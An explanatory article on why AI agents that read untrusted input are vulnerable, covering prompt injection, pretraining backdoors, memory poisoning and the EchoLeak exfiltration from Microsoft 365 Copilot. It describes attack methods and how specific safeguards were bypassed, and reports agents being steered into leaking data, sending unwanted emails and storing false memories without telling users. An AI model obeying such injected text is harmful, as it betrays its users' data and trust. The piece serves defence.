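# AI agents that read untrusted input: which security assumptions fail, and what to change before granting access to private data

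## How an AI agent can mistake data for instructions

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as email, a browser or a command line. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, reads that text, carries out any tool call it contains and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. An agent that sorts someone's correspondence needs access to it, and more access tends to increase both how useful an agent is and how much damage it could do.

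Much of what an agent reads is untrusted input, meaning content that someone other than the user or the operator (the business that built its product on the model) could have written or altered. Anyone can send an email or publish a web page, and many people can edit a shared file. The agent may mistake a sentence in such content for an instruction and act on it with the user's own access. Criminals have begun to try this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that contained hidden instructions and were written to manipulate AI assistants as well as people.

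### One request, step by step

After years of avoiding the word "agent", the programmer Simon Willison (2025) settled on a definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model).

Suppose a user types "summarise my inbox". The harness assembles a context window, the single sequence of text that the model reads before producing its next output. It contains the operator's standing instructions, then a description of each available tool, then the user's request. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that requests the unread messages. The harness runs the request against the mail server with the user's credentials and appends the senders, subject lines and message bodies to the sequence. The model then works from the whole sequence, including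 the emails. It may request an attachment or open a link mentioned in a message, and the harness appends those results too. When the model has no more calls to make, it writes the summary and the loop stops.

Each stretch of the finished sequence has its own possible authors:

| Text in the context window | Who could have written it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The operator |
| Tool descriptions | The operator, or the outside supplier of a tool |
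| "Summarise my inbox" | The user |
| Subject lines and message bodies | Anyone who has the user's address |
| Attachments, linked pages, calendar invitations | Anyone who can send, publish or edit one |
| Notes from earlier sessions | The agent, perhaps repeating a stranger's words |
| Earlier tool calls and drafts | The model, under the influence of all the rest |

In a busy inbox the strangers' share is easily the largest.

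*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers usually tag each stretch of text as a system instruction, a user message, the model's own output or a tool result. These roles are ranked, and the model should use a tool result as information and never obey it. But the tags are part of the same sequence as everything else, and whether they have any effect depends on the model's training. Delimiters and role labels are good engineering, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), but "they do not create a hard security boundary".

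OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack on the agent in the company's Atlas browser. An attacker emails the user a message that tells the agent to forward tax documents to an outside address. The user then asks the agent to summarize unread mail. The agent reads the message and, if it follows the instruction, sends the documents. No component malfunctions in the ordinary sense. The mail server delivers a message, the harness opens the mailbox with valid credentials, and the sending tool sends the email the agent gives it.

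### Prompt injection and data poisoning

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types that text into the application, usually to override the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in content that the agent reads while doing a task for someone else, as in the tax-document email.

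The direct form of prompt injection was noticed first. The phrase "prompt injection" appeared in a tweet in May 2022, and that September Willison (2022) proposed it as the name for the whole class of attacks in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which one line in a passage to be translated overrode the instruction to translate it. Willison traced the fault to how developers used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by joining their own instructions and the user's text into one string. The attacks mostly embarrassed the developers. For instance, a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot was soon posting whatever strangers told it to.

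*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in content the model will retrieve instead of typing them into the conversation. The researchers demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on that page could steer it even when a human visitor could not see them. The researchers also listed email as a channel, since an attacker can send a message to an assistant instead of waiting for it to find a web page. They compared a model reading retrieved text to a computer running arbitrary code.

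Data poisoning means planting material in a training set or other data store to change a model's later behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written by cyber agencies from five countries, lists both data poisoning and prompt injection as ways to manipulate an agent. The two differ mainly in timing. An injected email works while it is in the context window, whereas poisoned training data alters the model before the task begins. Poisoning an agent's memory resembles both, because text that an attacker plants there enters the context window during a later task.

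### The comparison with SQL injection

The name "prompt injection" alludes to an older flaw, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's text into the command, a malicious visitor can type something that the database executes. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they send the command with a placeholder and supply the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a value, never as a command.

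In 2022, Willison hoped for a language model that would take instructions and data as separate inputs, as parameterized SQL queries do. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already did this, and that injections in the text still worked. *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) was published four days after he named the problem. In it he wrote that he had no idea how to prevent prompt injection reliably, although he knew how to prevent SQL injection. By April 2023 he thought "parameterized prompts" would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

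David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns security professionals that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is available. A database engine handles commands and values differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference. Some processors can likewise tag memory by its purpose. A language model has no such built-in separation. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far, and it processes the operator's instructions and a stranger's email in the same way. On this view, filters that look for attacks, training that favours genuine instructions and markers around outside text all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

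In his example, a recruiter's system tells a model to score each CV against the requirements. One candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

David C prefers to classify this as another long-known problem, the confused deputy, in which someone who lacks certain privileges induces a program that has them to act on his behalf. The candidate cannot add himself to the interview list, so he gets the recruiter's system to do it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a costlier scenario, in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and payments. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted identity took every action.

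Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its privileges, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He therefore wants organisations to treat it as a permanent risk, limit the damage with rules outside the model, and consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

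### How much the argument proves

A language model does only predict the next token, but nothing in its architecture prevents it from learning that an order inside a tool result is almost never obeyed.

Developers train models to distinguish instructions from data. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It recognises three kinds of principal, meaning a party whose instructions carry weight: Anthropic, operators and users. Documents, search results and tool results are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note their presence but not follow them directly. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a comparable "chain of command" that gives each instruction an authority level.

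Training of this sort seems to help. Ye and colleagues gave agents a command line and a file of secrets, then asked them to summarise a web page that contained a hidden, fake user command to upload the file. All but one of the models complied in at most 2% of attempts; the exception, a smaller open model, complied in 26%. Since models have no built-in boundary between data and instructions, these rates should be much higher if training had no effect. But when they kept the command and changed the text that accompanied it, the attack succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts on every model.

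Ye and colleagues offer an explanation for the gap. A model might resist an attack because it identifies the text as tool output, which would protect it against any wording, or because the request resembles attacks from its training, which protects it only against familiar ones. To find out how models represent the source of a text, the researchers wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the tag's effect on those activations. When the researchers then put user-style text inside a tool tag, the classifier mostly identified it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

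This is better evidence for the NCSC's position than the remark about next tokens, because it shows that the boundary is missing inside working models. However, outsiders can read internal activations only in models with public weights, so closed commercial models could differ.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to turn the argument into a theorem. They start from the embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a token inside the model. The word "forward" has the same embedding in the user's request and in a stranger's email. Now take any internal representation and guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. With equal numbers of each, the best possible guesser errs with probability

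½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if those distributions never overlap. Any overlap leaves some error. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text flows into the same computation that decides on tool calls, and that a finite amount of training cannot certify a model's behaviour over the endless ways of encoding one message. They conclude that no mechanism inside this shared pipeline can guarantee perfect prevention.

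The word "perfect" matters a lot here. The theorem would hold whether the guesser erred every third time or only once in 2,000 times, as it would if TV were 0.999. The overlap is obvious for single tokens, but later representations have absorbed the surrounding text and its tags, and for those the paper assumes overlap instead of deriving it. The classifier results make this assumption plausible. The formal property also doesn't match the everyday problem well. It requires that two encodings of the same message have the same effect on tool calls and refusals, so a model that obeyed every order in every email, however encoded, would satisfy it.

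Pant and colleagues write that defences are not all equally ineffective. They exempt designs in which separate encoders process trusted and untrusted text, or in which software outside the model authorises the tool calls. Their result limits what a model can guarantee by itself, but a system built around the model can still enforce firm rules.

The architecture doesn't guarantee a boundary between data and instructions, but training may still stop most attacks. That is less reassuring when someone is deliberately attacking, because an average error rate describes inputs that arrive by chance, and an attacker searches for the ones that fail. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a gatekeeper that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, which leaves the attacker the other 1% to use. OpenAI built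 an automated attacker that improved by trial and error against its Atlas agent, and trained the agent on the attacks that worked. It still expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully "solved".

Unlike a SQL database, which should never take orders from a web form, an agent is expected to act on some of what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to summarise a software issue, finds that it depends on another issue, and reads both. An agent also has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. An attack differs from these cases in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have trouble establishing where an instruction came from. Even an agent that obeyed no outside instructions could still be influenced by what it reads. If a tool's description contains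 misleading usage examples, for instance, the agent can copy them into its own calls. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that separating instructions from data, if it can be done, would prevent a large share of prompt injections, but probably not all.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker can do. Here the attacker controls text that the agent will read, such as an email, a calendar invitation, a web page or a comment on a software project, and can hide that text from human readers. An adaptive attacker also revises the attack after seeing how the target responds, and often needs only a subscription to the same assistant to practise. In poisoning attacks, the attacker controls some of the documents in a training set or some of what an agent stores in memory.

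The attacker works entirely by getting the agent to use access that it legitimately has. He doesn't have the passwords to the user's accounts and hasn't broken into the user's computer. He cannot edit the operator's instructions, the harness code or the model's weights, although poisoned data may influence the weights indirectly. He also does not talk to the victim's agent.

What an attacker can gain depends on the agent's access. David C advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker could use the agent's tools directly. If an assistant can only read mail and display a summary, the most likely harm is a false summary, which may still be serious if it recommends a fraudulent payment. If the assistant can also send messages or load web addresses, exfiltration (sending private data to someone who should not have it) becomes possible. Greshake and colleagues foresaw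 injected emails that make an assistant send copies of those emails to the user's contacts.

An agent can cause harm without leaking data. In a demonstration by OpenAI, its automated attacker placed an email in a test inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. An agent that works unattended can do more harm because it can complete more steps before anyone notices. The NCSC repeated that warning in August 2026, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026), and urged organisations to limit agents' access and keep the ability to shut them down.

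An attacker with these powers puts several working assumptions of ordinary security practice under strain.

| Assumption | Why people rely on it | Case that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Large datasets dilute bad data | A few false records barely move an average | Material planted in training sets and agent memory |
| No click means no breach | Phishing has usually needed a person to open something | EchoLeak, an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data |
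| The browser keeps sites apart | Browsers stop one site's code from reading another site's data | Browser agents inside logged-in accounts |
| An authenticated supplier is safe to obey | Authentication shows who sent a message | Alibaba Cloud's tool, and the instructions that came with it |
| Passing a test means secure | Repeatable tests catch known faults in ordinary software | Attack tests on current models |
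| Security requires a model that cannot be fooled | The model chooses the tool calls | CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from decisions |

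## Data planted in advance, in training sets and agent memory

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it is trained to predict each next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from the public web. No developer can read the whole collection first. Its size seems to offer some protection, since a few bad pages among hundreds of millions ought to have little effect.

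A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as an unusual phrase, is present. Otherwise the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

### Count against percentage

In earlier pretraining experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption the attacker needs more documents as models grow, and the attack looks less practical.

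Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

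The researchers used a simple backdoor meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That amount is a very different share of the smallest and the largest training set:

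| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if the share had to stay at 0.0035% | 250 | About 5,400 |
| Documents needed at the older assumption of 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

The poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22 and the backdoor worked just as well.

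The same pattern appeared elsewhere. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained public model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also tried fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. There the backdoor made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. A formula they fitted to those results gives the attack success rate as

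0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same range, so nobody should extrapolate far from it.

A plausible reason that clean text doesn't remove the backdoor is that it almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to make the model unlearn what the trigger means. Larger models may also learn more from each example. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen et al., 2025) compared 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones picked up harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly.

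Dilution still protects a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens, using larger fractions than backdoor research does, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly C × ε^a, where C and a vary with the model's size and the stage of training, and it shrinks as ε does. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to corrupt a percentage of the training data, while a backdoor can work with a fixed number of poisoned examples, even in a larger dataset.

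### How outsiders reach a training set

In its own summary of the experiment, Anthropic plays down the result's value to attackers. It argues that their main limit is getting control of a page that a developer will include in a training set, rather than the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one such page could simply make it longer.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) had already examined ten popular datasets and shown that attackers could poison them. The curators of many datasets published lists of web addresses instead of copies of the content, so a page could change after they reviewed it and before someone downloaded it. Anyone who bought an expired domain on the list could change what it served. Other datasets relied on scheduled snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, where a malicious edit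 only had to survive until the snapshot. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the price of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public dataset, at about $60. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning attack of this kind.

As a partial fix, they also patched the most popular download tool to check each file's integrity, which detects content that has changed since the curators saw it. For snapshots, they recommended random timing or a delay long enough for moderators to undo bad edits. But an integrity check can't detect text that was already malicious when the curators first collected it.

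More recent work looks at that remaining gap. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections, where a stranger can add text to someone else's page. They estimated the chance that a comment reaches a finished training set by multiplying three probabilities:

- 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages had a comment section.
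- 71.9% of simulated comments survived when software extracted the page's text.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for language and quality.

The product is about 0.13%, or roughly one crawled page in 750. That rate is low, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, the open dataset whose filters they used. Advertisements did not work, because their content does not appear in the text such crawlers extract.

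Graf and colleagues then combined their estimate with the figure of 250 documents and concluded that an attacker would have to comment on between 100,000 and a million pages, which automated posting could manage. This step is weaker than the rest. Their simulated comments averaged under 40 words, whereas the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens and were largely gibberish. For good ethical reasons, they also simulated the comments on stored pages, so the estimate doesn't account for any spam protection that would have blocked a real campaign. Large AI companies may also crawl and filter pages differently. Curation evidently makes it much harder, but not impossible, for outsiders to plant text in a training set.

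### From gibberish to harmful commands

For an agent with access to private data, a backdoor that makes it take actions is more worrying than one that makes it produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the 250-document result does not show memory access or exfiltration, and does not prove that so few documents could install complex data-stealing behaviour in a leading model. Anthropic also said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for more harmful behaviour.

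In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a command-line agent download and run a script of the attacker's choosing. The simulated attacker could only add documents to the pretraining data. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% was poison, then turned them into agents using only clean data.

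The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a company's name inside a file path, which can turn up in an innocent request from the user. They ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once.

| Result for the 4-billion-parameter agent | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
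|---|---|---|
| At least one success in 32 attempts | 10.5% | 92.7% |
| Success in a single attempt | 1.8% | 50.9% |

The first row describes an attacker who can wait while many users encounter the trigger, and the second is closer to the risk in any one task. In both rows, the file path is the more worrying trigger because no one has to inject anything. Its success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on tests of general ability, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

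This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one. At 0.1%, the poison was roughly 500,000 short documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. With 250, the attack failed completely in all five combinations of model size and trigger that the researchers tried, so 250 documents is not a reliable estimate for agents that run commands.

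The comparison is not quite fair, because these documents averaged about 200 tokens. A set of 250 therefore held about 50,000 poisoned tokens, an eighth of the amount in the gibberish experiment. The results of the smaller runs are also too erratic to show whether the number of poisoned documents still matters more than their percentage for this kind of behaviour. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rates for the small, medium and large models were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from one run each.

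### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Between pretraining and release, developers train a model further to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. This further training might erase whatever an attacker planted.

Souly and colleagues found some support for that hope. They took models that had been poisoned to switch to German when they saw a trigger, and trained them on examples in which the assistant answered German questions in English. For a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. For the half-trained public model, the rate fell almost to zero. But these examples targeted the behaviour that the researchers had planted, and a developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists cannot target it so precisely.

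Hu and colleagues tested the more realistic situation, in which the clean training didn't deal with the trigger. This training had three stages: worked examples, preferences between safer and less safe answers, and practice on command-line tasks. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

Graf and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a different kind of poison, a preference for one brand over another that needed no trigger. At the highest poison rate, the 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and ordinary instruction training cut that gap to 2.6 points. Larger models kept proportionally less of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues saw. The missing trigger may explain the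 difference, since ordinary training examples can change a general preference but rarely affect a response that stays hidden until its trigger appears.

All of these models are tiny compared with commercial ones. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad at full scale, but they lacked the resources to test this. They also note that many developers now add a phase of training on high-quality data after pretraining, and that its effect on poisoning is unknown. Their backdoor produced one fixed command, and nobody knows whether a backdoor that adapts to its surroundings would be as durable. Still, given the 2026 evidence, developers should not count on later training with clean data to remove a backdoor.

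### Screening the data and checking its origin

Poisoned data that looks like ordinary writing is hard to filter out. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones, then checked the set with several anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example's quality and safety. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. Hu and colleagues wrote their poisoned text as plausible technical prose and expect it to be similarly hard to catch.

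*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes having a model rewrite the training data, which could destroy a trigger without anyone having to find it. Whether this works seems to depend on what the attacker planted. When Graf and colleagues tested rewriting, it removed gibberish but left about two-thirds of the planted claims intact, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the text, including any planted claim.

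An alternative is to check provenance, meaning where a document came from and who could have changed it. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers separate visitors' comments from a page's main text and treat text that appears between two crawls as riskier. A stricter rule is possible for closed collections. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) studied a store of building regulations that a model searches when it answers questions. The most effective defence excluded any document whose digital fingerprint was missing from an approved list, regardless of its content.

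Even that had two gaps. The system had already extracted descriptions from each document when indexing it, and poison in those descriptions still reached the model. The list also could not distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine new amendment, which users of a regulations database often need. A provenance check can confirm that a document is the one somebody approved, but that person still has to notice any poison in it.

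Anthropic nonetheless describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must commit first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. That advantage depends on the defender knowing what to look for. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what the agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent eventually has to issue a command, and ordinary software can block that command or ask a person to confirm it.

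### Text that outlives the session

Many agents now keep notes on the user's preferences, projects and past decisions in a persistent memory, and the harness adds these notes to the context window in later sessions. An attacker can therefore plant text there in advance, without tampering with a training set. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by a co-lead of the security organisation's work on memory poisoning, distinguishes an agent that only processes untrusted input from one that "carries it forward".

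A large store offers little protection here either. An agent usually retrieves the few entries that best match the task, so a planted entry competes only with others on the same subject. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack on a searchable document store that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents for each targeted question.

#### MemoryTrap

In early 2026 Cisco described a way to take over the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A user asked the agent to set up a software project from an untrusted source and approved the installation of the packages the project needed. Package installers can run code, a long-known risk, and in this case the code rewrote the agent's memory files. Claude Code loaded the start of those files into its system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context window, so the attacker's text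 had the same authority as the operator's instructions.

The change persisted across all projects and sessions, even after the computer restarted. When the researchers asked where to store a secret key, the agent recommended putting it in a source file shared with others and gave no warning. Nothing leaked during the demonstration, but a developer who followed the advice would have exposed the key.

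In Claude Code 2.1.50, Anthropic stopped putting user memories in the system prompt. This gives planted text less authority but does not stop a program from writing it. According to Cisco, Anthropic's position is that the agent fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including any script running under it, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install.

A good argument for that position is that an attacker who can run code on someone's computer can do plenty of damage without an AI agent. The attack also goes beyond the usual threat model, in which the attacker only supplies text. But memory gives the attacker a place to hide advice, so the user can delete the suspicious project and still receive that advice for months from a tool he trusts. The Cisco researcher Idan Habler also warned in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and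 users* (2026) that one poisoned memory can spread to other users and to subagents, the helper agents to which a main agent delegates work. He wants organisations to govern memory as strictly as passwords and identities.

#### One email and a false memory

In July, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* that an attacker can put false memories into personal agents without running code. The attacker used indirect prompt injection in a single email and never saw how the agent reacted. The researchers used a real mail server and mixed the malicious email with harmless ones.

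An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false fact or preference, gave no sign of this in its reply to the user, and behaved differently in a later session because of the memory. Attacks on OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) when it ran on GPT-5.4. Attacks on an agent built with Anthropic's development kit and running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 40 of 56 (71.4%). The attack remained effective against defences that screened the incoming text, strengthened the model or restricted the surrounding system.

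Users are unlikely to notice data planted in an agent's memory, because these agents normally hide their tool calls and few people read the files or databases where an agent keeps its notes. Many agents also check the inbox on a schedule while the user is away, and message the user only if something seems urgent.

There is no equivalent here of the Claude Code patch, because these agents are meant to save useful facts from email. But the attack relied on the model not mentioning the new memory to the user. The harness could instead report every write to memory, along with the email that prompted it, so that users would be notified whether or not the model mentioned it. Users might learn to ignore these notices, as they ignore many others.

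Defences against ordinary prompt injection do not fully cover memory poisoning, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of the problem. One reason may be that a false memory need not look like an instruction by the time it takes effect. Labelling each memory with its source helps only if the labels help distinguish planted memories from genuine ones. That is harder in a real inbox, where most of what is worth remembering also comes from outside. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a system that ranks memories from untrusted sources lower. In its initial setup, every planted memory was labelled untrusted and every genuine one internal, so the label alone identified the planted memories. The study's later collections mixed the sources.

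### Training data and memory compared

| | Training set | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write to it | Anyone whose text survives crawling and filtering, and anyone who contributes fine-tuning examples | The agent, and through it anyone whose text it reads; also any program running under the user's account |
| Who feels the effect | Potentially every user of the model | One user, or everyone who shares the memory |
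| When the effect begins | After the next training run | As soon as a later session loads the entry |
| How long it lasts | As long as the model stays in use, unless further training removes it | Until someone corrects or deletes the entry |
| How to find it | Screen the data, search the model for unknown triggers, watch the agent's actions | Read the entries and trace each one to its source |
| How to remove it | Corrective training, or a new model trained on cleaner data | Delete the entry or restore an earlier copy |

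For someone deploying an agent, memory is the more immediate concern. Poisoning a training set is slow and uncertain, and the attacker cannot choose which company's model will be trained on the text or who will use it. By contrast, an attacker can plant a false memory with a single email to a chosen person. However, the person who runs the agent can inspect, wipe or switch off its memory, while only the developer can retrain a commercial model.

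Deleting the memory file is not always enough. Cisco's demonstration code also changed the user's settings so that the memory feature came back on after the user had disabled it. An agent may also have acted on a false entry before anyone found it, and any insecure code it wrote will remain after the entry is deleted.

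## EchoLeak, an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Security training for office workers mostly covers what they open and click. A phishing email usually does nothing until someone follows its link or runs its attachment, so employees who do neither have generally been safe. This caution protects them less when an assistant searches the mailbox, because the assistant reads messages they have never opened.

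EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025, and it became public that June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the shared catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later wrote a case study, *EchoLeak*, from the public record without reproducing the attack.

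### An outsider's email beside internal files

Copilot answers questions by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context window before the model answers. According to Ravia, Copilot's collection included the user's mailbox, OneDrive files, Office documents, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history.

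Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could email an employee. Copilot's search selected material by relevance, and a stranger's email could be as relevant as an internal report. Aim Labs found that Copilot retrieved the lab's test email when asked about various topics.

After the attacker sent the email, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, and the search put the email in the context window next to internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions to pick out sensitive information and write it into the web address of an image in its answer. The browser automatically requested the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server.

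Anything in the context window could leak this way, including the earlier conversation, the retrieved documents and details such as the user's name. For each answer, the context window held only part of the data Copilot could read. But the attacker didn't need to know which files existed, because the search found them and the model picked out the sensitive details.

"Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to click on anything or open the email, though he did have to use Copilot. Aim Labs' earlier versions of the attack required more from the user. The first required him to click a link in Copilot's answer, and another required him to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar SharePoint site.

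Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted input makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another example of the confused deputy problem, with Copilot as the deputy.

Ravia also describes EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application. Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The two views are compatible because earlier attacks also hid stolen data in web addresses, but Ravia says they needed the user to point the assistant at malicious content or could extract only limited data.

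### Four protections that failed

Microsoft had not left Copilot undefended. Four protections stood between the email and a successful, unnoticed leak:

| Protection | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep malicious text away from the model | It did not recognise the email as an attack |
| Link redaction | Remove outside links and images from Copilot's answers | It recognised some valid ways of writing a link and missed others |
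| Content security policy | Let the browser load images only from approved domains | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch outside addresses on request |
| Source references | Show the user which documents an answer drew on | The email could make Copilot leave it out |

The classifier's task is the hardest. Ravia points out that an injection can hide in almost any topic, tone or language, and that good collections of real examples to train on are scarce. It is also normal for a work message to ask its reader to do something. He considers detection inherently difficult, but not impossible.

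Link redaction and the content security policy are deterministic safeguards, meaning rules that ordinary software enforces without relying on the model's judgement. The redaction code didn't cover all the syntax it was supposed to, and the policy's list of approved domains included a service that would forward requests to anyone. Closing either gap would have stopped this leak, however persuasive the email was.

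Completeness is hard to achieve, though. The approved list that Ravia published had more than 20 entries, several of which allowed every subdomain of a large Microsoft service. Whoever maintains such a list has to know what an attacker could make each service do, and keep checking as the services change.

The missing reference is a smaller failure and is easy to fix. Copilot's harness retrieves the documents, so it could list them all without relying on the model to mention them. The answer would then at least have shown that Copilot had read an email from a stranger.

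### Severity, fix and exploitation

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which makes it critical. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the ratings behind the score: an attacker could attack Copilot over the network with little difficulty, no privileges and no action by the user, and could cause a serious loss of confidentiality. If the attack had required a click, the score would have been 8.2.

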